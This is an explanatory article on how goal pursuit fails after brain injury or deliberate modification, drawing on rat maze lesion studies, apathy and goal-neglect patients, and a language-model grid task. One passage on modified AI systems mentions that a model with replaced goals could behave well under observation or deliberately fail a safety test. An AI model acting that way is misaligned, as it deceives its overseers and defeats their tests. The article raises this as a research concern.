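# How goal-directedness degrades in damaged or modified systems

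## What pursuing a goal requires, and what can fail

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour to bring about some outcome. Brain injury can reduce it in people and other animals, and a broken component or a deliberate change by an engineer can reduce it in machines. The system's abilities often survive. For example, a patient who still knows how to cook may stop cooking, or a program that can still write code may work on something nobody asked for. Such cases are hard to diagnose because a system that has stopped pursuing a goal can look just like one that has become unable to reach it.

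Someone pursuing a goal changes her actions to get around obstacles while still seeking the same outcome. For example, if she goes out for milk and the corner shop is closed, she walks on to the supermarket. The detour is better evidence of her goal than the first walk was.

A thermostat does something similar with far fewer resources. Its owner picks a set point, which is the value at which a feedback system holds a variable. If the set point is 20 degrees and a sensor reads 18, the two-degree gap is the error signal, and the thermostat keeps the heating on while the room is too cold. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. But a thermostat can only respond to a cold room by switching the heating on, so if the boiler breaks, it keeps closing the same switch indefinitely.

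A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, but it has no setting that anyone could change, as a thermostat does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* makes roughly this distinction, between systems that only appear to have goals and systems with a mechanism that stores goal information, and proposes to tell them apart by intervening. This is easy with a thermostat, because someone can turn the dial down to 16 and see that the room cools.

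By the definition neurologists usually use, a thermostat is not goal-directed. In *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018) count an action as goal-directed only if it takes account of the current value of the outcome and the drawbacks of the action. They contrast this with habit, a learned response to a stimulus that takes account of neither. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. This definition is awkward for studying damage because it makes ability part of goal-directedness, and the interesting cases are those where a system has one without the other.

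Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which is a problem for any formal score of it. Their example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. If the mouse keeps heading for the cheese, it seems to want it, but an observer can't tell whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering and a determined search look identical. The objection is weaker when an observer compares one system before and after an injury, because they can keep the description of the goal fixed and check only whether behaviour still fits it. It is stronger when the injured system seems to be after something new, because the observer has to guess what that is.

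### The parts of goal pursuit

A shopper has to do several distinct things to get milk. She has to represent the goal (milk, not shopping in general) and value it enough to go out in the rain. She has to keep it active while she chats with a neighbour on the way, which is called goal maintenance. She has to choose a route and walk it. If she comes out of the shop with only bread, she has to notice the error and go back in. A fault in any one of these can leave her without milk.

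Researchers divide the sequence in different ways. Le Heron and colleagues distinguish a system that computes value, a motor system that acts, and a mediating system that lets value activate the motor system. They treat persistence and learning from outcomes as further points where pursuit can fail. *The anatomy of apathy* instead divides the sequence by time into choosing whether to pursue something, persisting with it, and evaluating the result. None of these divisions is a list of separate brain parts, and Le Heron and colleagues themselves doubt that valuing, mediating and acting exist in the brain as discrete entities.

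Questionnaire answers suggest that some parts of goal pursuit vary together. Morris, Manohar and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directedness deficit in Huntington's disease*, gave apathy and impulsiveness questionnaires to 42 people with the gene for Huntington's, a degenerative brain disease, and to 20 healthy people. Answers about attention, planning, starting things and seeing them through clustered into a single component, the only one of three on which the Huntington's group scored worse. One disrupted mechanism could produce this cluster, but so could several mechanisms damaged by the same disease. Self-report cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires tasks that test one part without relying on another.

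### Five outcomes of damage

Damage can make a system perform badly in five ways that look alike from outside. The system may lose a capability, lose its drive, keep a goal that no longer governs its behaviour, replace its goal with a different one, or divide its behaviour among competing goals.

An experiment on rats shows how alike different failures look. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, Croxson, Walton and colleagues (2014) used a T-shaped maze. One arm held four food pellets behind a 30-centimetre wire barrier, and the other held two pellets and no barrier. Before surgery, the rats climbed for the larger reward on more than 75% of trials. The researchers then damaged the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, in one hemisphere. They also depleted dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large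 role in motivation, in either the same hemisphere or the opposite one. The injured rats at first climbed on fewer than 20% of trials, while rats given sham surgery averaged 72%.

Capability is what a system can do when a task calls directly for it. To test whether a rat that settles for two pellets has lost the capability to climb, researchers can remove the easy option. According to Le Heron and colleagues, rats that avoid the barrier because of dopamine loss still climb it when there is no other way to the food.

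Or perhaps the rat has lost drive, meaning that it can climb and would still rather have four pellets, but they no longer motivate it to make the effort. If each pellet is worth *v* to the rat and the effort of climbing subtracts *c*, the larger reward is worth 4*v* − *c* and the smaller one 2*v*, so the rat should climb whenever 2*v* is greater than *c*. A rat that used to climb may stop if the value of food halves or the effort of climbing doubles. If both arms have equal barriers, the choice is between 4*v* − *c* and 2*v* − *c*. The effort cancels out, so any rat that climbs at all should take the four pellets.

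Croxson and colleagues ran this control, and in a second experiment rats with only frontal damage moved back to the larger reward on most trials. They still lagged behind the others after three days, so the researchers gave them two more days. This is good evidence that the rats could climb and still preferred more food, although these barriers were only 20 centimetres high, which weakens it slightly. The result doesn't show whether the rats valued food less or had become more averse to effort, since either change would produce the same pattern.

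The formula is a small utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal. The rat's habit of climbing on three trials out of four is part of its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An observer can estimate a policy by counting actions, but can only guess at the utility function that explains it, and many different utility functions will fit the same counts.

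A third possibility is that the rat has the goal but the goal does not control its behavior. Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, found that in early trials, rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial frontal region, first turned into the high-reward arm as often as healthy rats but then failed to climb the barrier. They infer that the region helps an animal keep to a course of action and has little to do with choosing one. That may be right, but the rats could also have turned that way out of habit after weeks of training, and a rat with weakened drive might well set off and then balk at the barrier. Their follow-up test with weighted levers counts against a general loss of drive, because the lesioned rats worked as hard as the others.

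Lost drive and a goal that does not govern action can be hard to distinguish in practice. A system that has lost drive does little, while one whose goal does not govern its actions may do a lot. The second system may even be able to state its goal correctly, but what it does next depends on habit or on something close at hand.

A rat whose goal has been replaced is as capable and energetic as ever, but it pursues something else, such as a dark corner at the end of the low-reward arm. Putting equal barriers in both arms would not bring it back to the four pellets. An experimenter could move the dark corner to see whether the rat follows it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats an agent as a policy that takes in a history and a goal and returns an action. In a system built like that, someone could swap the goal without changing anything else, and the system would use all its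 skills to pursue the new goal.

Division among competing goals is the hardest of the five to detect, because the system still partly pursues its original goal. A mild form occurs in an undamaged AI system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a target square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The model still reached the target 98.9% of the time, so a tester who recorded only success would have missed the key's influence almost entirely.

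### What a dissociation can establish

In a dissociation, one function is impaired while another survives, which is evidence that the two depend on partly separate mechanisms. Croxson's rats with frontal damage, for example, could still climb but were no longer willing to. But the impaired task may simply be harder. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies repeats the standard example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody takes as evidence that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

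The usual remedy is to find a second patient with the opposite pattern. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this a double dissociation in 1955. The classic pair comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the theory of the day, which held that material had to pass through short-term memory to reach the long-term store. Another patient, KF, contradicted that theory because he could recall only the first of two digits and yet learned new material normally.

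Even a reversed pair can mislead. Suppose that two tasks draw on one shared resource, and that the first task withstands mild damage and then collapses while the second declines steadily. The figures here are invented:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20 | 40 |

A single system damaged to different degrees can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Patient A may do better on the first task than on the second, and patient B the reverse, while A still beats B on both. The stronger pattern is a crossover, in which A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other. One shared resource cannot produce a crossover, provided that more of it never makes performance worse, because whichever patient has more left must do at least as well on both tasks. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*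 (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) uses the same reasoning to prove that no single source of conscious information can explain measures of awareness that move in opposite directions.

Croxson and colleagues found that nine rats with one-sided frontal damage made altered choices about effort but had no bias towards turning left or right, while nine others with one-sided dopamine loss in the midbrain had a turning bias but chose normally. The frontal rats' reluctance to climb was therefore not a side effect of lopsided movement. Drive may also have separable parts. *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* cites lesion studies in which anterior cingulate damage disturbed choices about effort but not choices about waiting, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, did the reverse.

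Researchers disagree about how far to trust the inference from double dissociations to separate modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system whose components the investigators damaged one after another, and argues that the resulting double dissociations need not, and typically will not, reveal how the system divides into modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that networks with no separable components can also produce double dissociations, a caution that applies directly to artificial neural networks. Davies replies that a double dissociation, like other scientific evidence, shifts the balance between rival explanations without proving one of them. It seems most useful when those explanations make different predictions about the next test.

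### Damage and deliberate change

All this reasoning depends on an assumption Davies takes from the psychologist Max Coltheart, that injury can remove or impair components of a mind but cannot add new ones. If so, whatever an injured patient does must come from parts that were there before, perhaps in a new combination. When a patient seems to have acquired a new goal, the first explanation to consider is that an old habit or appetite is no longer restrained.

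An engineer who retrains a neural network or edits a program can add a goal, strengthen an existing one, or create a new route from goal to action, all without changing the system's skills. Replaced goals are therefore a more serious possibility in modified machines than in injured brains, and a deficit after retraining is weaker evidence about how the original system worked than a deficit after injury.

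Developers often alter AI systems, and the five outcomes have different implications for safety. A model that has lost its capability or its drive may be harmless, although one that has lost only its drive still has capabilities that someone else could use. If a goal no longer governs the model's actions, or competes with other goals, the model is unreliable. A model whose goal has been replaced may be as competent as before while pursuing something its developers did not choose, and a test of competence would not detect the change. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat coherent, goal-directed behaviour as a precondition for an AI system to pursue unintended goals.

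Poor performance is ambiguous here for the same reason as in the maze. Arghal and colleagues note that a model's consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than its goals. They let their model see the whole grid partly because language models, including the leading ones, did badly with a partial view, which made it hard to tell weak ability from weak pursuit of the goal. They also raise a problem that does not arise with rats: a model with the wrong goals could behave well under observation, or fail a safety test on purpose, if doing so served those goals.

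## Patients who can act but rarely start

In medicine, apathy is a loss of motivation that leaves a person doing less than they used to. Doctors compare patients with their own past, so being naturally quiet does not count as apathy. *The neurobiology of apathy in depression and neurocognitive impairment in older adults* gives a 2018 definition that requires a fall in goal-directed activity lasting at least four weeks and affecting at least two of three areas: behaviour and thinking, emotion, and social life.

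Le Heron and colleagues publish an interview with one such patient, a woman with disease in the small blood vessels of her brain. She used to read, knit and sew her daughter's clothes, and now she mostly watches television. When the doctor asks what stops her from reading, she says that nothing does and that she can't be bothered. She isn't unhappy. She laughs about annoying her husband, and she still enjoys the cinema when her daughter takes her.

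Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, place apathy at the mild end of a range. Patients with abulia, in the middle, are more passive, speak little unless spoken to, and show less emotion. Patients with akinetic mutism, at the severe end, are awake but barely move or speak. Patients can move along the range as they get better or worse. Sibille, Hantson and colleagues (2016), in *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage*, trace the term "akinetic mutism" to a 1941 paper by Cairns and coworkers. One of their patients, a 61-year-old woman with bleeding around the brain, turned towards loud sounds and voices but said nothing.

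Some patients do almost nothing on their own but act quite normally when someone prompts them. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit, and many regard it as the most severe form of apathy. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 19-year-old woman in Corsica who developed it after carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest before walking home, and after sunset they found her still sitting there. On another day she lay down under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she stayed in the same spot as the shade moved away.

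The same review describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several small strokes, he never started the conversation in seven years of appointments with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the neurologist asked a question, which he answered briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he said nothing was on his mind. His memory was intact and his general intellectual level high, although he did very badly on one card-sorting test.

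Prompting can reveal an ability that these patients were not using, much as removing the easy option from a maze does for a rat. It doesn't always work, and when it does, it doesn't show what the patient was missing. A person who says "get up and have breakfast" has chosen the goal, picked the moment and added some social pressure, and the patient may have lacked any of these.

### Patient KD

Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, measured lost initiative in KD, a 41-year-old man. Strokes on both sides of his brain had damaged the globus pallidus, part of a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia that help to select and start actions. KD recovered physically within days, but he had changed from outgoing to reserved. He lost his job and then did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit.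 He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

Three neurologists examined him on four occasions and found normal strength, coordination and eye movements. His IQ was normal and he did not score as depressed on any of three scales. He scored 8 out of 12 on the initiative and interest parts of an apathy questionnaire, where anything above 4 is abnormal.

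Adam and colleagues then gave him two tasks that needed only eye movements. The first imitated a traffic light. KD looked at a red light that turned amber and then green, when he had to look across at a target. If his eyes moved *t* milliseconds after the green, he won 150 × *e*^(−*t*/100) pence. The prize started at £1.50 and lost almost two-thirds of its value every tenth of a second. If his eyes moved before the green, he paid a fine of 10 pence.

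People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, and by then the prize has fallen to 20 pence. To win more, a player has to plan the movement during the amber light and gamble on when the green will come, because the amber's length varied around an average of three-quarters of a second. Healthy volunteers' early movements clustered around 63 milliseconds after the green, which paid about 80 pence. Their ordinary reactions came at about 280 milliseconds and paid about 9 pence. With these payoffs, gambling earns more than waiting unless nearly four in five gambles come too soon.

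The volunteers, men of about KD's age, moved early on 42% of trials, and half of those movements came before the green signal. KD moved early on 8%, and most of those movements came too soon. The volunteers' rate of gambling rose from 31% in the first hundred trials to 45% in the third hundred, while KD's was 8% at the start and 7% at the end. He earned 14 pence a trial, compared with their 18.

A cautious man who dislikes fines might also wait for the green light, but the second task had no fines. A target appeared to the left or right, and KD had to look at it as fast as he could. At any time only one side paid money for quick movements, and the paying side switched without warning every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy volunteers took 206 milliseconds to look at the paid side and 219 to look at the unpaid side. KD took 235 and 236. His speed was within the normal range, so he could do the task,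 but the money made no difference to it. Since even healthy people sped up by only 13 milliseconds, a missing effect in one man would be weak evidence by itself, but KD's results on medication make it more convincing.

### KD on dopamine drugs

KD first took a single dose of levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine. An hour later, he responded early on 14% of the first hundred trials of the traffic-light task and 43% of the last hundred. He now looked towards the paid side in 211 milliseconds and the unpaid side in 238. His apathy improved moderately over eight weeks of regular treatment. His doctors later stopped the levodopa and, after four weeks without medication, started him on ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he talked more freely, took more interest in events around him and found a job. His apathy score fell to 4.

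| | Early responses | Winnings per trial | Paid side | Unpaid side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 42% | 18p | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| KD on long-term levodopa | 33% | 23p | 206 ms | 242 ms |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 183 ms | 208 ms |

In the levodopa row, the first two figures come from 24 weeks into treatment and the reaction times from 12 weeks.

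KD took these tests many times, and practice explains some of his improvement, since even without medication his eye movements were faster than before treatment. But practice should have made him quicker in both directions, whereas on levodopa he sped up towards the paid side and slowed slightly towards the unpaid one. When he stopped the drug, the gap between the two sides shrank and was no longer significant, and his winnings fell back to 13.7 pence a trial. Six volunteers who repeated the tests after an hour, without levodopa, hardly changed.

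Adam and colleagues compared levodopa with a placebo in healthy volunteers and found no significant difference, but they report no placebo test for KD. His expectations may therefore have improved his performance, though it is hard to see why optimism would slow his eye movements towards the unrewarded side. He also started ropinirole after months of practice, so his better scores on it don't show that it is the better drug.

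It is less clear where in the brain the drugs worked. KD's lesions were incomplete, and a scan showed a healthy dopamine supply to neighbouring parts of the basal ganglia. The drugs could have acted on those parts, on what was left of the globus pallidus, or on the frontal cortex. Adam and colleagues mapped nerve connections in 12 healthy men and found that the area KD had lost connects more strongly to frontal regions involved in valuing outcomes than to the motor cortex. This fits a problem of motivation, assuming KD's brain was wired like theirs.

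Neither task measured how much KD valued the money. He may have cared little about a few pence, or he may have cared as much as anyone but no longer moved his eyes sooner because of it.

### Squeezing on instruction and squeezing for money

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, ran an experiment to separate those two possibilities. They tested 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, who all had damage on both sides of the brain to the globus pallidus and the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. They compared these patients with 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine in the striatum and are often apathetic too.

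All the participants squeezed a handgrip under two conditions. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win various sums of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and so gives a rough measure of emotional arousal.

When squeezing a grip for money, patients with Parkinson's disease adjusted their force to the sum at stake, but patients with auto-activation deficit did not. The two groups did equally well when told how hard to squeeze, which suggests that the patients with auto-activation deficit could still control their grip. The money also seems to have still mattered to them, since their skin responded to the sums on offer as much as the Parkinson's patients' did.

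These patients seem able both to value rewards and to squeeze, so the fault most likely lies between the two. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the evaluation of rewards. In the scheme of Le Heron and colleagues, the mediating system, which lets value activate the motor system, has failed.

The skin response is the weakest step in this argument. Sweating shows that a patient noticed something and reacted to it, but not necessarily that he wanted it. The comparison group was also ill, so matching it does not prove that a response is normal, and with 13 patients in each group the study could have missed a modest difference. Some case histories suggest that valuing can fail as well. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and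 who ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. The professor said that he had no appetite and ate "by principle". Neither man seems to have still wanted things and merely failed to pursue them.

In *To engage or not engage*, a group of stroke patients had a weaker grip than healthy people but still squeezed harder when the reward was high, so failing to squeeze harder for more money is not a general effect of stroke. Nor is it unique to basal ganglia damage. *Why Don't You Try Harder?* reports that money had less effect on the grip of patients with major depression than on that of healthy people. Higher stakes also made squeezing feel harder to the depressed patients and easier to the healthy people. A tester who measured only how hard patients squeeze for money could not tell these conditions apart, which is why the instructed squeeze and the skin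 recording matter.

### Other ways to become apathetic

In other patients the fault seems to come earlier, in how they value rewards. Le Heron and colleagues describe experiments in which people with Parkinson's disease, or with an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels, could accept or refuse offers of a reward for physical effort. The apathetic patients accepted fewer offers. They mostly turned down small rewards and would still work hard for large enough ones. Their pupils, which normally widen at the prospect of a reward, also widened less, whereas in the handgrip experiment an involuntary sign of interest seemed to survive.

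Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, looked for the same pattern in seven people who had injected a home-made stimulant containing manganese. Manganese poisons the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra, a nearby source of dopamine. On each trial, participants saw a tree with 1 to 15 apples and decided whether to squeeze a handgrip, at 60% to 110% of their maximum force, to collect them. The patients needed more apples than healthy people did to agree to a given squeeze, but for a given number of apples they agreed to about as much effort. Chong and colleagues infer that the patients had become less sensitive to reward but that their sensitivity to effort was normal.

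Seven patients is a small sample for that inference. Both measurements come from the same yes-or-no choices, and in principle they should agree. If a patient wants twelve apples for a squeeze that others will do for nine, he will refuse that squeeze when the tree has nine apples, and so look unwilling to make the effort. By chance, a real difference could have reached significance on one measure and not the other. The study is stronger evidence that these patients needed more persuading than it is for any explanation of why.

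Apathy can also occur without any clear insensitivity to money. In *Apathy scores in Parkinson’s disease relate to EEG components*, people with Parkinson's disease squeezed a handgrip for $1, $10 or $50, shown on a screen. The apathetic patients varied their force with the reward, as did the other patients and the healthy volunteers. An inability to respond to these rewards therefore does not explain their inactivity at home.

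One difference may be that people in an experiment are told what they can win and when to start, which mostly doesn't happen in ordinary life. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes a test closer to ordinary life, with patients who had a form of frontotemporal dementia that changes behaviour. The researchers furnished a room with each patient's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, expecting these to tempt the patients to explore, but they did not. The researchers consider four explanations, including that the patients no longer valued the things in the room and that they valued them but could not turn this into action. Patients might sit still in either case, so watching them cannot show which of these two explanations is right.

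The neurologists Levy and Dubois, whose work Palmisano and colleagues summarise, distinguish three kinds of apathy. Some patients fail to connect their emotions to what they do, some have trouble making plans, and some have auto-activation deficit. *Profiles of motivational impairment and their relationship to functional decline* compares dementias and also points to more than one kind. In people with Alzheimer's disease, trouble with planning and getting started was worse than loss of pleasure. In semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of words and objects, loss of pleasure was worse than either. KD's insensitivity to reward is therefore one route to apathy, and his case can't show how common that route is.

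### When drive and thinking recover separately

If drive and thinking depend on partly separate mechanisms, one should sometimes recover without the other. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows a patient in whom this seems to have happened. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen assistant whose circulation stopped after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he didn't speak or start anything without prompting, and he described his mind as completely empty. He also had trouble with memory, planning and switching between tasks.

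Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, LD's scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He went shopping regularly, chose films to watch and reported dreaming again. His score on a general test of thinking rose only from 124 to 127 (healthy people score about 140), and his free recall on a memory test fell from 15 items to 13 (healthy people recall about 39). He could now start simple activities by himself, but he still relied on other people for anything that needed a plan.

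These numbers make the contrast look a little cleaner than it is. Over the same period, LD improved from 3 words to 9 when asked to name words beginning with a given letter, and from 16 to 29 when asked to name ink colours while ignoring the printed words, though both scores were still low. There is also no common scale for comparing a 75% gain in a motivation rating with six extra words.

Riveros and colleagues link the pattern to the location of the damage, which mostly spared the lower part of the striatum. They argue that this part belongs to a circuit for motivation and the upper part to a circuit for thinking. LD had other injuries, including reduced blood flow to the frontal lobes, so his case fits their theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

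*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex. His initial problems with memory and abstract reasoning faded over the next 12 months, but his initiative did not return. After the hospital staff got him up and dressed each morning, he would go back to bed or sit in an armchair for the rest of the day.

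LD seems to have ended up with more drive but less clear thinking than the salesman. If so, damage to a single shared resource could not produce both differences. But nobody gave the two men the same tests, so the comparison rests on clinical descriptions.

### Dopamine treatment in other patients

LD's doctors also tried levodopa. They raised the dose to 750 milligrams a day, compared with KD's 300, and saw no change, possibly because much of LD's striatum was destroyed, while KD's was intact and could respond to extra dopamine. Similarly, Sibille and colleagues expect dopamine drugs to work less well in akinetic mutism if the injury has destroyed the tissue that carries the receptors.

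Their two patients also show how easily a doctor could overestimate a drug's effect. Both women took levodopa for about three weeks and did not get worse when they stopped. The first was still mute when she stopped, but her speech had largely returned after six weeks. The second had recovered fluent speech by six months. If they had stayed on levodopa, it might well have looked like the cause of their recovery. The evidence from KD is stronger because he began treatment nine months after his strokes, got worse without medication and improved again on the second drug. For brain injury in general, Palmisano and colleagues report that most support for dopamine drugs is anecdotal and that researchers need better trials.

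Dopamine may also treat only part of the problem. In one experiment that Le Heron and colleagues describe, people with Parkinson's disease made choices about effort and reward on and off their usual medication. Off it, they turned down more offers of a large reward for great effort. Apathy instead made patients turn down small rewards. Extra dopamine might therefore help an apathetic person work for a large reward but leave them unmoved by small ones, such as having music in the flat.

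## Patients who know the goal but act on something else

Unlike apathetic patients, who do too little, some patients with brain damage are active, but their actions have little to do with the goal, even when they can state it. Duncan and Baddeley recount two examples in *The central executive component of working memory*. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it. In the other example, an examiner gave a man scissors and string and asked him not to cut the string yet. He started cutting at once. When someone pointed out the mistake, he replied, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it," and carried on.

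Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, use the term goal neglect for disregarding a task requirement that one has understood and remembered. For a long time researchers had only scattered observations of it. To study it properly, Duncan needed a task that would produce it often.

### The letter-monitoring task

In a sample trial of Duncan's task, the screen first shows the words WATCH RIGHT. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers then appear one after another, each for a fifth of a second with a gap of the same length. The person has to read aloud the letters on the right and ignore the numbers. Five of the first ten pairs are letters: X E, B C, H A, L Q and T M, so the person should say E, C, A, Q, M.

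Next, a plus or minus sign flashes for a fifth of a second. Plus means she should watch the right for the rest of the trial, and minus means the left. The last three pairs are 8 5, N F and R Y. After a minus sign, she should switch sides and say N, R. If she ignores the sign, she will say F, Y.

This error is easy to miss because on half the trials the sign points to the side the person is already watching, so someone who never uses the sign still gets those trials right. Duncan and Baddeley therefore scored the trials in groups of four, and a person passed a group only by getting at least one "stay" trial and one "switch" trial right.

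Ninety healthy adults aged 29 to 47 took the test. Most picked up the task quickly, but 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 still knew the rule. Nobody began until they could say what each sign meant, sheets of paper marked PLUS and MINUS lay on the correct sides of the table, and all 15 stated the rule correctly after the twelfth trial.

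At least some of them could switch quickly enough. The experimenters had asked everyone to repeat the rule, and they now asked half the participants after every trial which sign had appeared. Seven of the 15 began to follow the sign within the next eight trials and kept doing so. In a second group, of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenter eventually pointed out each mistake, and everyone ended up following the sign. These people could follow the sign all along, but the original instruction was not enough to make them do it.

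Duncan and Baddeley also tested seven people with head injuries whose scans showed damage mostly in the frontal lobes. Five of them ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, compared with one in six of the healthy adults. The group was small, but the difference was large, and in 1996 Duncan and colleagues described neglect as "extremely common" after frontal damage.

The patients also did rather badly on the Culture Fair, a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Healthy people with low scores were prone to neglect too. It was almost certain in those more than one standard deviation below average and never occurred in those more than one above, though few people fell at either extreme. Duncan argues that fluid intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes, so both tests measure much the same thing. He would therefore not see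 lowered intelligence as a rival explanation for the frontal patients' neglect.

Correlations can't settle whether he is right, and intelligence doesn't fully explain goal neglect. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, found that adults who rated themselves as inattentive showed more neglect on the letter task, even after allowing for fluid intelligence. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (Arabacı, Cakir and Parris, 2024) provides more direct evidence about the frontal lobes. The researchers applied magnetic pulses for 20 minutes over the left prefrontal cortex of 26 healthy young adults. After adjusting for age and reasoning ability, they found less neglect than after a sham treatment. The study is small and the result depends on that adjustment, but unlike the correlational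 studies, it changed the brain and then looked for a change in neglect.

### More instructions, more neglect

Duncan's later experiments mostly suggest that people drop a rule because of how much the experimenter told them beforehand, rather than how much they have to do at once.

*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) describes an experiment from 2008 in which people saw two digits on a screen, usually with a coloured shape around each. If the shapes matched in colour or in form but not both, people had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both respects or in neither, they had to do nothing. One group learned only these rules, while the other also learned to add the digits whenever no shapes appeared. The experimenters then told the second group, correctly, that digits without shapes would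 not appear in the main part of the experiment.

From then on both groups did the same task, but the people who had learned the useless extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. A common error was to press a key when the shapes matched in both respects, and people often made it while still remembering the correct rule.

The order of instructions can affect whether people act on a rule they know. In another of Duncan and Baddeley's experiments, 38 adults did the letter task and also pressed a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. In the first block of trials, those who heard about the dots first missed about three on average, while those who heard about them second missed between six and seven. Everyone could state the rule for the dots afterwards, and all began responding to them when the experimenter pointed out the omissions. The groups were small,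 and Duncan and Baddeley wanted to see the result repeated.

Some of what looks like neglect is probably forgetting. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each. They counted a rule as neglected if the person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened with 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases the person could still state the rule at the end, so about 18% of all the rules were neglected but not forgotten. Forgetting did not explain the link with intelligence, because the correlation between following the rules and Culture Fair scores was 0.57 with or without the forgotten rules.

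Duncan first proposed that people turn instructions into a "task model", a mental plan of the whole task with limited room. As the plan fills up, the rules compete for space and the weaker ones drop out. Bhandari and Duncan then found a problem with this account using two-part tasks, such as one part about pictures of vehicles and another about pictures of books. Extra rules about vehicles made people neglect the other vehicle rules more, but extra rules about books did not. If all the rules shared one limited store, the extra book rules should have had the same effect. Bhandari and Duncan now think the difficulty is in picking out the few rules that apply at a given moment, which is harder when the irrelevant ones are closely related.

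They also found that neglect developed over the first few trials, as people tried to turn the instructions into action. That suggests people still had the rules after the briefing and lost them when they began using them. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* gives this some support. It tested the prediction that complicated instructions leave a weaker trace of each rule in the prefrontal cortex, which would explain why they lead to more errors. People did make more errors, but the traces were no weaker. Failing to find a difference is never strong evidence, but it is what one would expect if people knew the rules and failed to apply them.

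The demands of the moment may still play some part. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people missed more targets when working with four rules than with two, although only one rule applied at a time, which fits Duncan's view. But Biondo (2018) got mixed results when she made the task itself harder in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*. Extra difficulty seemed to cause neglect only when it was closely tied to the event people had to respond to. She also found that neglect early in a task looked like a failure to build the plan, while later neglect looked more like a lapse in watching for the cue. A person who follows a rule for ten minutes and then stops may therefore have a different problem from one who never starts.

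### Errands and subtasks

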